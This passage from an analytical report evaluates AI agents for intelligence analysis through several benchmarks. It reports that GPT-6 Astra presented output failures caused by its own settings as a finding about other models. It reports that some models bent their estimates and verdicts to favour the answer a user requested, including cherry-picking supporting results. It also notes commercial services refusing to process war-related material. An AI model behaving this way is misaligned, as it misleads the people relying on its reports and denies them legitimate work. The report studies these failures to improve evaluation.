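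That comparison rules out relevance as the main explanation, but not chance. A cluster counts as used if the agent draws on any of its passages, so larger clusters are more likely to be used by chance. If an agent picked each passage with a probability of 20%, regardless of repetition, it would use 20% of single-passage clusters and 59% of four-passage clusters (1 − 0.8⁴). The audit therefore does not show that agents treat repetition as a sign of importance, although a fact that appears only once is still less likely to reach the report.

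### A stronger underlying model

To test whether a better model would remove these patterns, Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent, changed nothing else, and ran both versions on 20 questions.

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation in the last third of the run | 43.4% | 42.7% |
| Used evidence that came from the first third | 38.9% | 39.4% |
| Correlation between variety of evidence and neglect | 0.515 | 0.496 |

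The results barely changed, which the researchers take as evidence that the patterns come from the agent's workflow rather than its model. If they are right, developers would need to change how agents check their notes and choose evidence, as well as upgrading the model.

But this was a small test of one agent, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. The table shows only how errors and evidence were distributed, so GPT-5 could have made half as many mistakes and still made about 43% of them late in the run. The test is therefore no evidence that a stronger model would fabricate just as often.

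### Repeated evidence and circular reporting

Favouring repeated evidence is sensible when the reports are independent, but it creates false confidence when they are copies (circular reporting). The following calculation is the author's illustration, not a result of the audit.

Suppose an analyst initially gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, so the odds are 1 to 9. A report supporting the claim is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, so each independent report multiplies the odds by 3. After five independent reports:

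odds = (1 ÷ 9) × 3⁵ = 27, or 27 to 1

This is a probability of about 96%. But if four of the five reports merely copy the first, the analyst has only one piece of evidence:

odds = (1 ÷ 9) × 3 = 1/3, or 1 to 3

The probability is then 25%, which is "unlikely" under Directive 203. An agent that mistakes the copies for independent reports would instead call the claim "almost certain".

The audit's grounding check would not catch this mistake, because all five documents support the claim. Grouping passages by meaning would not catch it either, since five witnesses to the same event and five websites that copied one article can produce equally similar text. To tell them apart, the agent would need to trace each report to its original source and count the distinct sources.

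## From exam questions to analysts' real tasks

The agents in the audit answered questions that researchers had picked to provoke errors. On other tests, language models score much higher or much lower, depending on how closely the task resembles an analyst's job. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, beat every human participant on a multiple-choice cybersecurity exam, but when tested on the daily work of Microsoft's threat analysts, it found fewer than a quarter of the attack techniques that experts had identified.

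### A multiple-choice exam

*CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag et al., 2024) tests whether models have overtaken people in general knowledge of cybersecurity. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions, each with four possible answers, from more than 100,000 pages of standards, books and research papers. Other models looked for mistakes, and human experts spent over 200 hours checking what those models had flagged. The full set has 10,000 questions, with smaller sets of 2,000, 500 and 80.

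Thirty people took the 80-question version from memory. The researchers excluded two who had no experience in the field but did suspiciously well, and who turned out to have used GPT-3.5.

People often quote the result as 91% for GPT-4o against 72% for human experts. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a survey of the field, do so too. But the 91% is GPT-4o's score on the 2,000-question set, while the people answered only 80. A fair comparison uses the same 80 questions for both:

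| Who answered | Average score on the 80 questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% |
| Five people with ten or more years' experience | 86% |
| All 19 people with some experience | 72% |
| Nine beginners | 47% |

The true gap was therefore 24 percentage points, not 19. But about half of the "experts" had five years' experience or less. The most experienced people came much closer to GPT-4o, and the best of them scored 89%.

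The exam mostly tested memory, but analysts can look things up. It also made the questions easier by always including the right answer among four options. An analyst who has to name the group behind a cyberattack has no such list, and the right name may not be in any of the documents.

### Questions about published intelligence reports

*GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026), a test released in October, came closer to intelligence work. The researchers collected 415 public reports, most of them analytical assessments, from 122 publishers, including think tanks, governments, UN bodies and human rights groups. They deliberately included publishers with a political agenda and recorded each publisher's biases.

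Google's open model Gemma generated 5,525 questions about these reports, along with the reference answers. The researchers ran Gemma on their own hardware because commercial AI services often refused to process material about wars and humanitarian crises. An agency that depends on such a service could have the same problem, and its agent might work only from the less sensitive documents.

The test has two parts. In the first, 15 search methods look through about 55,000 passages for the ones each reference answer cites. Every method returned a passage from the right report in its first ten results for at least 93% of the questions. Finding all the cited passages was harder. BM25, a standard keyword search, found 88% of them on average, which was about as good as the best neural methods and better than the commercial ones from OpenAI and Mistral. Keywords probably work well here because the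 questions are full of names, places and dates.

These results may overstate how well the search methods work. Gemma wrote each question from passages in one report, so the question is likely to share the report's wording, whereas a decision-maker's question might not. BM25 had also helped to select the passages that Gemma used for its reference answers. If BM25 missed an important passage, the reference answer could not cite it, and nobody would later count it as missing.

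In the second part, six open models received the right passages and answered 250 of the questions. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers from 1 (poor) to 3 (excellent). The table shows results for the best of the six, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, and counts any answer graded below 3 as flawed. The last column is an estimate based on the mix of questions in the full set.

| Type of question | Cited passages found by keyword search | Flawed answers, given the right passages | Answers graded (approximate) |
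|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 89% | 28% | 170 |
| Comparative | 88% | 38% | 30 |
| Inferential | 82% | 47% | 35 |
| Risk-oriented | 78% | 70% | 10 |

The model did worst on questions about what the evidence implies or what might go wrong, which are the closest to an analyst's own contribution. Many flaws were minor, but about 9% of all answers contained serious fabrications, 7% were badly wrong or incomplete, and 2% were refusals even though the passages contained the answer. Some smaller models refused up to 18% of the time.

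The 70% figure is especially uncertain because it rests on about ten answers. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The difference between factual and inferential questions is less likely to be due to chance.

### How good was the marking?

GPT-5.4 compared each answer with Gemma's reference answer, which could itself be wrong. When GPT-5.4 graded the full set of reference answers, it rated 8% of them clearly unfaithful to their sources, and it gave its top overall mark to only 66% of the question-and-answer pairs. The 250 questions in the reading test included some of the weaker pairs, so some "flawed" answers may reflect a bad question or a mistake in the reference.

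Three analysts also graded a shared sample of 100 pairs on six qualities, such as clarity and faithfulness to the source. All three gave the same mark 63% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. Solopova and colleagues attribute the low score partly to one strict grader and partly to the high marks that most pairs received, which make agreement by chance more likely. The graders were the paper's authors and their colleagues, who may have favored the benchmark.

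They disagreed mainly about whether a pair was excellent or merely acceptable. The same boundary separates sound answers from flawed ones in the table above, so a more lenient grader might have found far fewer flaws. The order of the question types is therefore more believable than the exact percentages.

GeopoliticalQA gives the model one set of passages and has it answer once. An iterative agent could search again for passages it missed the first time, which might help most with the risk-oriented questions. But Llama's flawed answers came when it already had the right passages, so more searching would not have fixed them, and the agent would have to detect errors in its reasoning instead.

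The benchmark also does not test whether a model can combine reports, since each question comes from one document. The readers were also fairly small open models, well behind the best ones available in late 2026.

### What Microsoft's analysts do all day

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CyberThreat-Eval*, built a test from the daily work of threat analysts at Microsoft. These analysts read public articles about cyberattacks and write reports that help customers defend themselves. One incident usually takes them several hours. The test follows their work through three stages:

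1. **Triage.** The model reads an article, or a short description of the incident, and decides whether it is worth investigating. If so, it assigns a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Experts had already done this for 488 articles.
2. **Deep search.** Starting from one article, the model searches the web for pages that add something new about the incident. This stage uses 55 articles.
3. **Report drafting.** The model extracts "indicators of compromise", which are traces such as a malicious file's digital fingerprint or an attacker's web address. It also matches the attackers' behaviour to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue, and writes short accounts of who was responsible and how the attack worked.

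The researchers tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that they had trained further on Microsoft's security data. The table shows the two models without extra training. The triage figures are for short descriptions.

| Stage | Measure | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Relevant articles that the model kept | 99% | 91% |
| Triage | Kept articles that were relevant | 36% | 40% |
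| Triage | Priority matched the experts' | 57% | 55% |
| Deep search | Pages with new information, per incident | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Drafting | Extracted indicators that were correct | 82% | 85% |
| Drafting | Named techniques that were correct | 28% | 35% |
| Drafting | Experts' techniques that the model found | 23% | 18% |
| Drafting | Accuracy of the account of the attacker, out of 5 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Drafting | Accuracy of the account of the cause, out of 5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

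### Too many articles and too few techniques

GPT-4o could still have saved the analysts time, even though its triage results look poor. Its percentages are consistent with it keeping 98 of 99 relevant articles, along with about 175 irrelevant ones. If all 488 articles were in the test, it filtered out about 215 and lost only one relevant article. That would help a team that otherwise has to read everything, but it would be much less useful if the team could read only 50 articles a day, because they would still have to choose among 273.

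Giving the models the full article instead of a description made them less selective. GPT-4o then kept all the relevant articles, but only 30% of those it kept were relevant. The other three models also kept a larger share of irrelevant articles. The full text contained more that could justify keeping an article, but it didn't help the models identify the relevant ones.

Unexpectedly, the retrained GPT-4o found an average of only 0.4 pages with new information in deep search, compared with 3.5 for the original. Chen and colleagues at Microsoft suggest that it searched less because the extra training had already given it more information about the incidents. That would be worse for an intelligence agency, since facts recalled from training come without sources.

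Matching attackers' behaviour to techniques in the catalogue was the hardest task. The catalogue has hundreds of entries, and an article may describe what the attackers did without naming the technique, so the models had to infer it. Depending on the model, between 65% and 82% of the techniques named were wrong, and the models missed more than three-quarters of the techniques on the experts' list.

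The models' small mistakes with indicators can waste an analyst's time. In one case, a model reported a commit ID, which labels one version of a piece of software, as the fingerprint of a malicious file. The two can look identical, so a reader would have to go back to the article to discover the mistake. A defender who searched a company's computers for that fingerprint would find nothing and might conclude that the computers were safe.

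The models' accounts of attackers often lacked detail. For example, an account of the hacking group WIRTE included little more than its links to Hamas. The experts wanted to know how long the group had been active, whom it usually attacked and how it got into their systems. The models were better at explaining how an attack worked, perhaps because articles usually describe this directly. When Palmieri and colleagues summarise the test, they mention only the failures with attackers and overall report quality.

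GPT-4o graded all these accounts, including its own. It gave its own accounts of attackers the lowest marks, so it does not seem to have favoured its own work. The researchers had revised its grading instructions over two rounds, using about 100 examples, until it agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time. Agreement could be lower on examples not used in the revision. The published marks for accounts of attackers by o3-mini and the retrained GPT-4o differ by no more than a thousandth of a point on any of the six qualities. One set may be a copying error, which makes o3-mini's 3.7 less certain.

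### An agent with outside checks

Microsoft's analysts also use the Threat Research Agent, an iterative agent the researchers built. It starts from an article, writes search queries, collects pages from the web and private databases, and filters them for relevance. After drafting a report, it checks technical details against outside sources such as VirusTotal, a database of malicious files and addresses. Experts then correct the draft, and the team uses their comments to improve the agent's instructions.

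The paper's text gives a 26-percentage-point gain in the accuracy of indicators, but its results table shows gains of only 2 to 5 points. GPT-4o's gain was 2.6 points, so the 26 may be a misplaced decimal point. With o3-mini, the share of the agent's listed techniques that were correct rose from 35% to 42%, although it found slightly fewer of the techniques experts had identified. The accuracy of GPT-4o's accounts of attackers rose from 1.5 to 2.7 out of 5. Extracting indicators with GPT-4o took about four times as long.

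Such an agent can add useful information even when its average scores are modest. In one anecdote, it reported that many MikroTik devices had come with a built-in administrator account and a blank password, which attackers had exploited. The human analyst had missed this despite reading several articles on the incident.

Cybersecurity is unusually well suited to outside checks. A program can look up a file's fingerprint in a database within seconds, although a new malicious file may not be listed yet. No equivalent database shows whether an informant is telling the truth or why a government has moved its troops. The improvement from adding VirusTotal is therefore weak evidence that a similar agent would improve much on political or military questions.

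All four models in *CyberThreat-Eval* are well out of date, and results on practical work can change quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, and people judge whether the results are as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate on these projects has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%. Newer models would almost certainly do better on Microsoft's tasks too, but the Remote Labor Index is a poor guide to how much better, because its projects are mostly design, media and software work.

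### Recent models on a research organisation's own work

Epoch AI, which studies trends in artificial intelligence, has tested more recent models on jobs that its own staff do. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Like intelligence analysts, Epoch's staff have to gather scattered information, decide what is important and explain it to people who will act on it.

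*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at well-defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than at jobs that called for judgment. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and staff now leave part of that work to AI.

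One failure is especially relevant to agents that work in several passes. While running a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own setting had caused them. An intelligence agent could make the same kind of mistake by misspelling a name, finding no records and reporting that the person has no known connections.

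In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six recent models. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two scored nearly the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. An agency choosing between them on benchmarks alone would have had no reason to expect such a gap.

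The models also tended to stick with their first attempt, a habit that worried Heuer in human analysts. Even with plenty of time for further passes, an agent can gain little from them if it uses them to polish its first idea. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the main findings.

They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This bias could affect any system in which a model judges its own work, as the Waterloo agent does. If a human analyst and an agent each draft an assessment and the agent's model chooses between them, it may pick the agent's draft even when the analyst's is better.

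Another test, AA-Briefcase, uses material more like an intelligence corpus. It gives models projects that would take people several weeks, with the information scattered over thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 did best but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the requirements.

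The 3% figure makes the model look worse than it is, because missing one requirement counts as failing the whole task. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 84% of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all 20 only about 3% of the time, since 0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.03. Its draft could still be useful, but someone would have to find the three or so faults in it, and a reader who doesn't know the material may not be able to.

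### One measured hallucination rate in 74 studies

The survey by Palmieri and colleagues, dated July 2026, covers 74 studies of AI in open-source intelligence, cyber threat intelligence and online investigations. More than twenty of them name hallucination as a concern. Only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinated on open-source intelligence data, and the rate was 4%.

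That number is a poor guide to other systems. Palmieri and colleagues describe the conditions as favourable and impossible to reproduce. The number is also far below the 22 to 32% of badly grounded claims in the audit of deep research agents, but the audit was a stress test and also counted misattributed claims. Neither figure gives the error rate to expect in an intelligence agency's routine work.

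The survey draws its 74 studies from a curated collection, and another team using the same search terms might end up with a somewhat different set. Some are background papers on language models rather than tests of intelligence tools. A few more measurements may therefore exist outside the survey. Still, if rates were measured routinely, a review of this size should include more than one such measurement.

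Researchers have also studied collection and analysis much more than verification, report writing and decision support, where an undetected error does the most damage. For now, Palmieri and colleagues recommend that AI help with collection and triage while people remain responsible for verification and the final report.

### Planted and deceptive sources

Every intelligence agent in the survey was tested only under benign conditions, meaning that nobody was trying to mislead it. Some of the 74 studies examine how false information can contaminate the databases that threat analysts use, or spread through communities of open-source investigators, but none of the papers that present a new system tested it against such a threat.

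The newer benchmarks leave much the same gap. About one in nine GeopoliticalQA reports tracks propaganda or disinformation, and so repeats false claims to describe them. Gemma was instructed to attribute such claims to a source. That tests a useful skill, because an agent that omits "state television claimed that" presents propaganda as fact. But the reports mark these claims as suspect, which a planted document would not do.

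When scoring deep search, *CyberThreat-Eval* counts a page as useful if it contains concrete information that the original article lacks, such as a new name, date or technical detail. The grader compares the two texts but does not check whether the new detail is true. A model would therefore earn as much credit for finding an invented detail, or one that ten websites had copied from the same source, as for a real discovery.

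Earlier experiments with planted errors do not fill this gap either. Singh and Pawar planted wrong numbers after an agent had read the company filing, so checking the filing could still reveal the errors. That check would not have worked if the filing itself had been forged, like the papers about uranium from Niger.

The closest evidence on outside material comes from SEAL-0, the benchmark with conflicting search results, where even IterResearch got most questions wrong. But conflict on the open web is mostly accidental. Someone who wants to deceive an agency can make a false document consistent with what the agency already believes, so no conflict appears.

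Researchers could test this directly by running the same agent on the same collection twice, once with a false document added and once without. They could then see whether the document changed the agent's conclusion, whether the agent noticed anything odd, and whether it warned the reader in its final report. They would have to repeat both runs many times, since an agent's answers can vary on the same documents.

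Such a test should also include true reports that look suspicious. An agent could otherwise do well by distrusting anything surprising, as some analysts did before the Iraq war. Suppose that 20 documents in a collection of 1,000 are false, and that an agent flags 90% of the false ones and 5% of the genuine ones:

false documents flagged = 20 × 0.90 = 18

genuine documents flagged = 980 × 0.05 = 49

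Only 18 of the 67 flagged documents, or 27%, would be false. If the agent discarded everything it flagged, it would lose 49 genuine reports, including many of the surprising ones that might have changed the analyst's mind. It would do less harm by keeping the documents, marking them as suspect and showing how the conclusion would change without them.

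## Whether conclusions hold when the request favours one answer

A customer, like an adversary, can push an agent towards a wrong answer, and can do so just by how they word a request. For example, a minister who has already announced that a rival state supplied a militia's drones may ask for evidence that the state did it, even though it is still unclear who supplied them.

Human analysts face the same problem. The WMD Commission found no case in which political pressure had made analysts change a judgment about Iraq, but it concluded that they had worked in an environment that did not encourage scepticism about the accepted view. Some of the pressure came from inside the CIA. When one analyst argued in late 2003 that Curveball had invented his reports, his office director accused him of "making waves".

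A language model has no career to protect, so one might expect it to resist this kind of pressure better than a person.

### The hospital merger test

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on a question with a known answer. Each model received invented price data for 50 hospitals over five years and could run code to analyse it. Eighteen of the hospitals had merged, and the researchers built in price rises of 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, with none in three other departments, for an average of about 4.2%. The rises built up gradually, so a competent analysis of the whole period after the merger would find an average of about 2%.

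The models received one of three requests. The neutral one asked them to "determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". The other two began "I want to show that", and one continued with the claim that hospitals raise prices, the other with the claim that they do not. Most models answered each request 30 times, and Google's answered 15 times. The researchers then relabelled the hospitals as shops and repeated all three requests, for a total of 2,160 responses.

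The better models tended to move their estimates in the direction the request favoured. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 moved their estimates strongly towards zero when asked to show no rise. The paper shows the size of each model's shift only in charts.

The requests also affected the choice of method. Few models allowed for the gradual build-up, and those that did were mostly leading models that had been asked to show a rise. Allowing for it is correct with these data, but it also produces a larger effect. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with such an analysis, even if the model chose the method because it gave the answer the customer wanted.

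### Does accuracy trade off against stability?

Allen and Peterson measure two qualities. "Intelligence" is accuracy under the neutral request, based on the typical error in a model's estimates for the six departments. "Integrity" is how well those estimates hold up when the request leans towards no effect:

integrity = −(neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) ÷ neutral estimate

A score of 0 means the estimate did not change, and −1 means it fell to zero. A model that estimates 4% when asked neutrally and 1% under pressure scores −0.75.

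The most accurate models were often the least stable, and newer models tended to be more accurate and less stable than older ones. Allen and Peterson suggest that one ability may make models both more accurate and less stable. A model that can analyse the data in several defensible ways has more ways to reach the desired answer, and it may also be better at inferring which answer the customer wants.

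The evidence for a general trade-off is weak, however. The paper gives no correlation coefficient. With fourteen models, a correlation would have to be at least 0.53 in size to be statistically significant by the usual test. Even a correlation of −0.6 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.86 to −0.10. These calculations also assume that the models are independent, but all fourteen come from four companies. The shop data confirmed the pattern, but only for the same fourteen models.

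The integrity score may also create some of the trade-off. Suppose pressure lowers two models' estimates by three percentage points each. An accurate model that falls from 4% to 1% scores −0.75, while an inaccurate one that falls from 15% to 12% scores −0.20 and looks much more stable.

The researchers also recorded a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero, so a model could calculate a 2% rise both times, call it "no effect" the second time, and appear to have changed its estimate. The test shows that leading models of 2025 changed their conclusions to suit the request, but it does not show that their ability was the reason.

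### Numbers and verdicts in newer models

None of the later studies described below repeats the hospital test or includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, but several use related tasks to test models newer than Allen and Peterson's.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) examined agents' calculations and conclusions separately. They had two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Some prompts described the agent as a researcher who believed it does. Others told the agent to try several defensible analyses and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

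| Prompt | Claude Code: runs supporting the hypothesis | Codex: runs supporting the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| States a belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Asks for supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief made little difference. The instruction to select supporting results reversed most of Claude Code's verdicts but hardly changed its estimates, so someone who checked only the calculations would have missed the problem. In half of its conclusions from the neutral runs, Claude Code quoted a rule it had set in advance, such as requiring four of six results to be negative and statistically significant. It did so in only two of 20 conclusions when the prompt asked for supporting results.

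A request for harsh criticism can distort a conclusion too. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave an unnamed model summaries of study results with different instructions. When the data showed a real effect, the model described it correctly in all 30 runs with neutral instructions, but wrongly cast doubt on it in 29 of 30 runs when told to look only for weaknesses. Agencies sometimes ask an analyst to argue against the prevailing view, and an agent given that job might abandon a sound finding.

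The model's conclusions were much more consistent when the data contained a clear reason to reject the result, though intelligence material seldom contains one. In one dataset, response length explained an apparent effect, and the model reached the right conclusion in all 120 runs, whatever the instruction.

Agents may resist blunt pressure more easily than a respectable-sounding request. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents refused to hunt for statistically significant results, but agreed when the researchers presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty.

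### How a loop could make it worse

The model in the hospital test was given all the data, whereas an agent that searches chooses its own evidence. If the minister's request names the rival state, the agent's first queries may name it too. As in the warehouse example, each pass then adds more about one suspect, and the notes appear to confirm the minister's view because the agent never looked into other suspects. The agents' preference for early and repeated evidence could make this worse.

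Checking the citations in the final report does not show whether the agent read a fair sample of the available documents, because every citation might be correct even if the sample was skewed. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about research agents in general.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured part of this loop. They built small collections of invented documents and asked agents simple questions, such as who had written a book. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong name and asked the agent to check it. The agent could search or open a document up to eight times in all. The table shows how many percentage points the wrong suggestion took off each of three measures.

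| Model | Correct answers | Runs in which the search returned opposing evidence | Runs in which the agent opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | None detected | About 0 | About 0 |

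The two GPT-5.6 models went wrong mainly because their searches missed the opposing evidence. When Sol opened opposing evidence, it never followed the user's wrong suggestion (0 of 66 runs). Qwen usually found the opposing evidence but often didn't open it. Haiku, GLM and MiniMax usually opened it but sometimes still gave the wrong answer.

In these results, the loss of accuracy did not consistently increase with model capability. Sol, the more capable of the two GPT-5.6 models, lost about as much accuracy as Luna, while Opus 5 lost none.

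Telling the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised GLM's accuracy by 30 points and Qwen's by 23. But MiniMax's accuracy fell by 10.5 points, even though it opened opposing evidence more often.

The experiment was limited by its short documents, which were only about 18 words long. Its search engine also matched keywords, so a query containing the wrong name returned documents about that person. An agency's search engine might do the same, but the result does not show that the models preferred supporting evidence.

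There is less evidence about longer research. *DeepRewind* (2026) varied the starting belief of a research agent running on GPT-4o. When the agent started from the least plausible of five beliefs, later evidence overturned 46% of the conclusions it had accepted along the way. However, the researchers chose that belief because it was implausible, and it did not come from a customer's request. None of these studies followed a request that favoured one answer through dozens of passes, with the agent rewriting its notes each time, to a finished assessment.

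Customers can also apply pressure after they see a draft. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) had six older models judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, then told them they were wrong, whatever they had answered. Jittham reports that accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points, but the paper's counts of changed answers imply a fall of about 13, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The models did no searching either.

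### When a request carries information

An agent should consider the information in a request, because the minister may know something missing from the collection, such as an ally's report about the drones. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, a correct suggestion from the user generally improved accuracy.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that deferring to a user is part of a more general and useful habit of revising answers in light of new information. They added suggested answers to multiple-choice questions and varied who suggested them. Models followed an apparently reliable source more often than the user, and followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference, which suggests that it was not just trying to please the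 user.

Making a model less deferential to users can also make it less likely to accept suggestions from reliable sources. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But it adopted a reliable source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, although half of the suggestions in this test were correct. Prompts that discouraged deference to the user also made models less likely to accept a reliable source's answer.

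Allen and Peterson have a reasonable reply to this objection in their own case. Saying "I want to show" that prices did not rise adds no information about prices. A helpful assistant could present the findings tactfully or suggest further analyses, but its estimate should stay the same. Still, some people would read those words as a request for the best case for one side. A model can properly write such a case if it labels it as advocacy rather than a balanced assessment.

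### Testing with opposite requests

In a paired test, testers give an agent the same documents and question twice, with the two requests favouring opposite answers. If neither request adds information, the two conclusions should match. To check that the agent still responds to evidence, testers can repeat both runs with a relevant new document.

This invented example uses the minister's question. The percentages are each agent's estimated chance that the rival state supplied the drones, before and after testers add a shipping record pointing to that state.

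| Agent | Request leans towards yes | Request leans towards no | Yes, with the record | No, with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 40% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Swayed by the customer | 65% | 15% | 85% | 45% |
| Stubborn | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If the test changed only which answer the request favours, an agent that ignores evidence and never changes its estimate would look as good as one that reasons soundly. The test therefore also adds a shipping record as new evidence, which should move the estimate by the same amount whichever answer the request favours.

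Testing requests that favour each answer also helps to identify why a conclusion shifts. Balani and Panda told their model to look hard for signs of an effect in a study too small to settle the matter. This made the model too confident that there was *no* effect, the opposite of what the instruction favoured. Allen and Peterson ran requests in both directions, but their integrity score uses only the negative ones.

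Adding a neutral version also helps show which of the two requests changed the answer. *FramingQA* (2026) keeps the text fixed and asks questions that are neutral, lean towards the correct answer or lean towards a wrong one. If the questions leaned only towards correct answers, an agent that always followed the lean would look accurate.

Testers need to run each version many times. Claude Code's change from 2 to 18 supporting verdicts out of 20 is unmistakable, but its change from 2 to 5 could easily be chance. Testers should also compare the queries and the documents opened, as Xiao and Yu did, because the remedy depends on where the versions start to differ. If the queries differ, the designer could withhold the customer's preferred answer from the part of the system that searches, much as Dimyanoglu's collector was not given the question behind its instructions. If the queries and documents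 match but the verdicts differ, the designer could have the agent commit to a rule for reaching its verdict before it sees the evidence.

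## Judging an unfolding war from the news available at the time

A conclusion that withstands pressure from the customer can still be wrong, and the mistake may be discovered too late, as with Iraq's aluminium tubes. A forecast with a deadline is easier to check, because anyone can score the forecaster's probability against what happened once the deadline passes. Forecasting also takes much of the same skill as intelligence analysis, since the forecaster has to weigh incomplete and conflicting reports and express the remaining doubt as a probability.

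### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two forecasters answer the same ten questions, and seven of the ten events happen. A cautious forecaster gives every event a 70% chance, and an overconfident one gives every event 95%:

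cautious: (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.21

overconfident: (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.27

Both forecasters expected all ten events to happen, but the overconfident one did worse than someone who always says 50%. The cautious one was also well calibrated, since the events it gave a 70% chance happened 70% of the time.

Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals choosing one of themselves as pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who is more likely to win. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster looks worse calibrated on these questions but is more useful, and has the better Brier score (0.0085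 against 0.0099, where lower is better).

### Eleven moments in the war with Iran

A March 2026 study tested five models on the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. It covered 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, such as the first strikes and Qatar's halt to gas production. For each moment, the models received the news published up to then and were asked for an analysis and a probability.

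The articles came from 12 outlets, including Reuters, Al Jazeera and Fox News. The researchers removed duplicate titles but kept different outlets' reports of the same event and counted syndicated copies as separate articles. The models therefore had to deal with circular reporting, as analysts do.

The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787, but each prompt held at most 480,000 characters, with the newest articles first. If later articles were as long on average as those in the first batch, only about 310 would have fitted in the final prompt. A model that stopped mentioning the pre-war talks may no longer have had the articles about them.

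The models answered 42 questions tied to particular moments, such as whether Iran would retaliate, and five broad questions repeated at each of the 11 moments. The researchers scored only the 42, based on whether each event had happened by the time they wrote, at least a week later. Some questions were loosely worded. A high probability might be a reasonable answer to whether Iran "could" begin pursuing ceasefire talks, even if talks were unlikely, but the researchers scored the answer on whether talks happened.

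The models could not search, and they answered each question once without seeing their earlier answers. The study therefore tests judgment on a supplied set of documents, which is only part of what an iterative agent does.

### How outcomes leak into a test

The war began after the models' training cutoffs, and the researchers excluded articles published after the moment each question was set, but one of the answers they print contains later news. The question, set on 28 February, was whether Iran would retaliate for the first strikes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied that Iran had already fired missiles at US bases in five countries, and named Iran's new supreme leader, who was appointed on 3 March according to the study. It put the chance of retaliation at 95%, the highest of the five models. The other four wrote as if the strikes on Iran had not happened yet.

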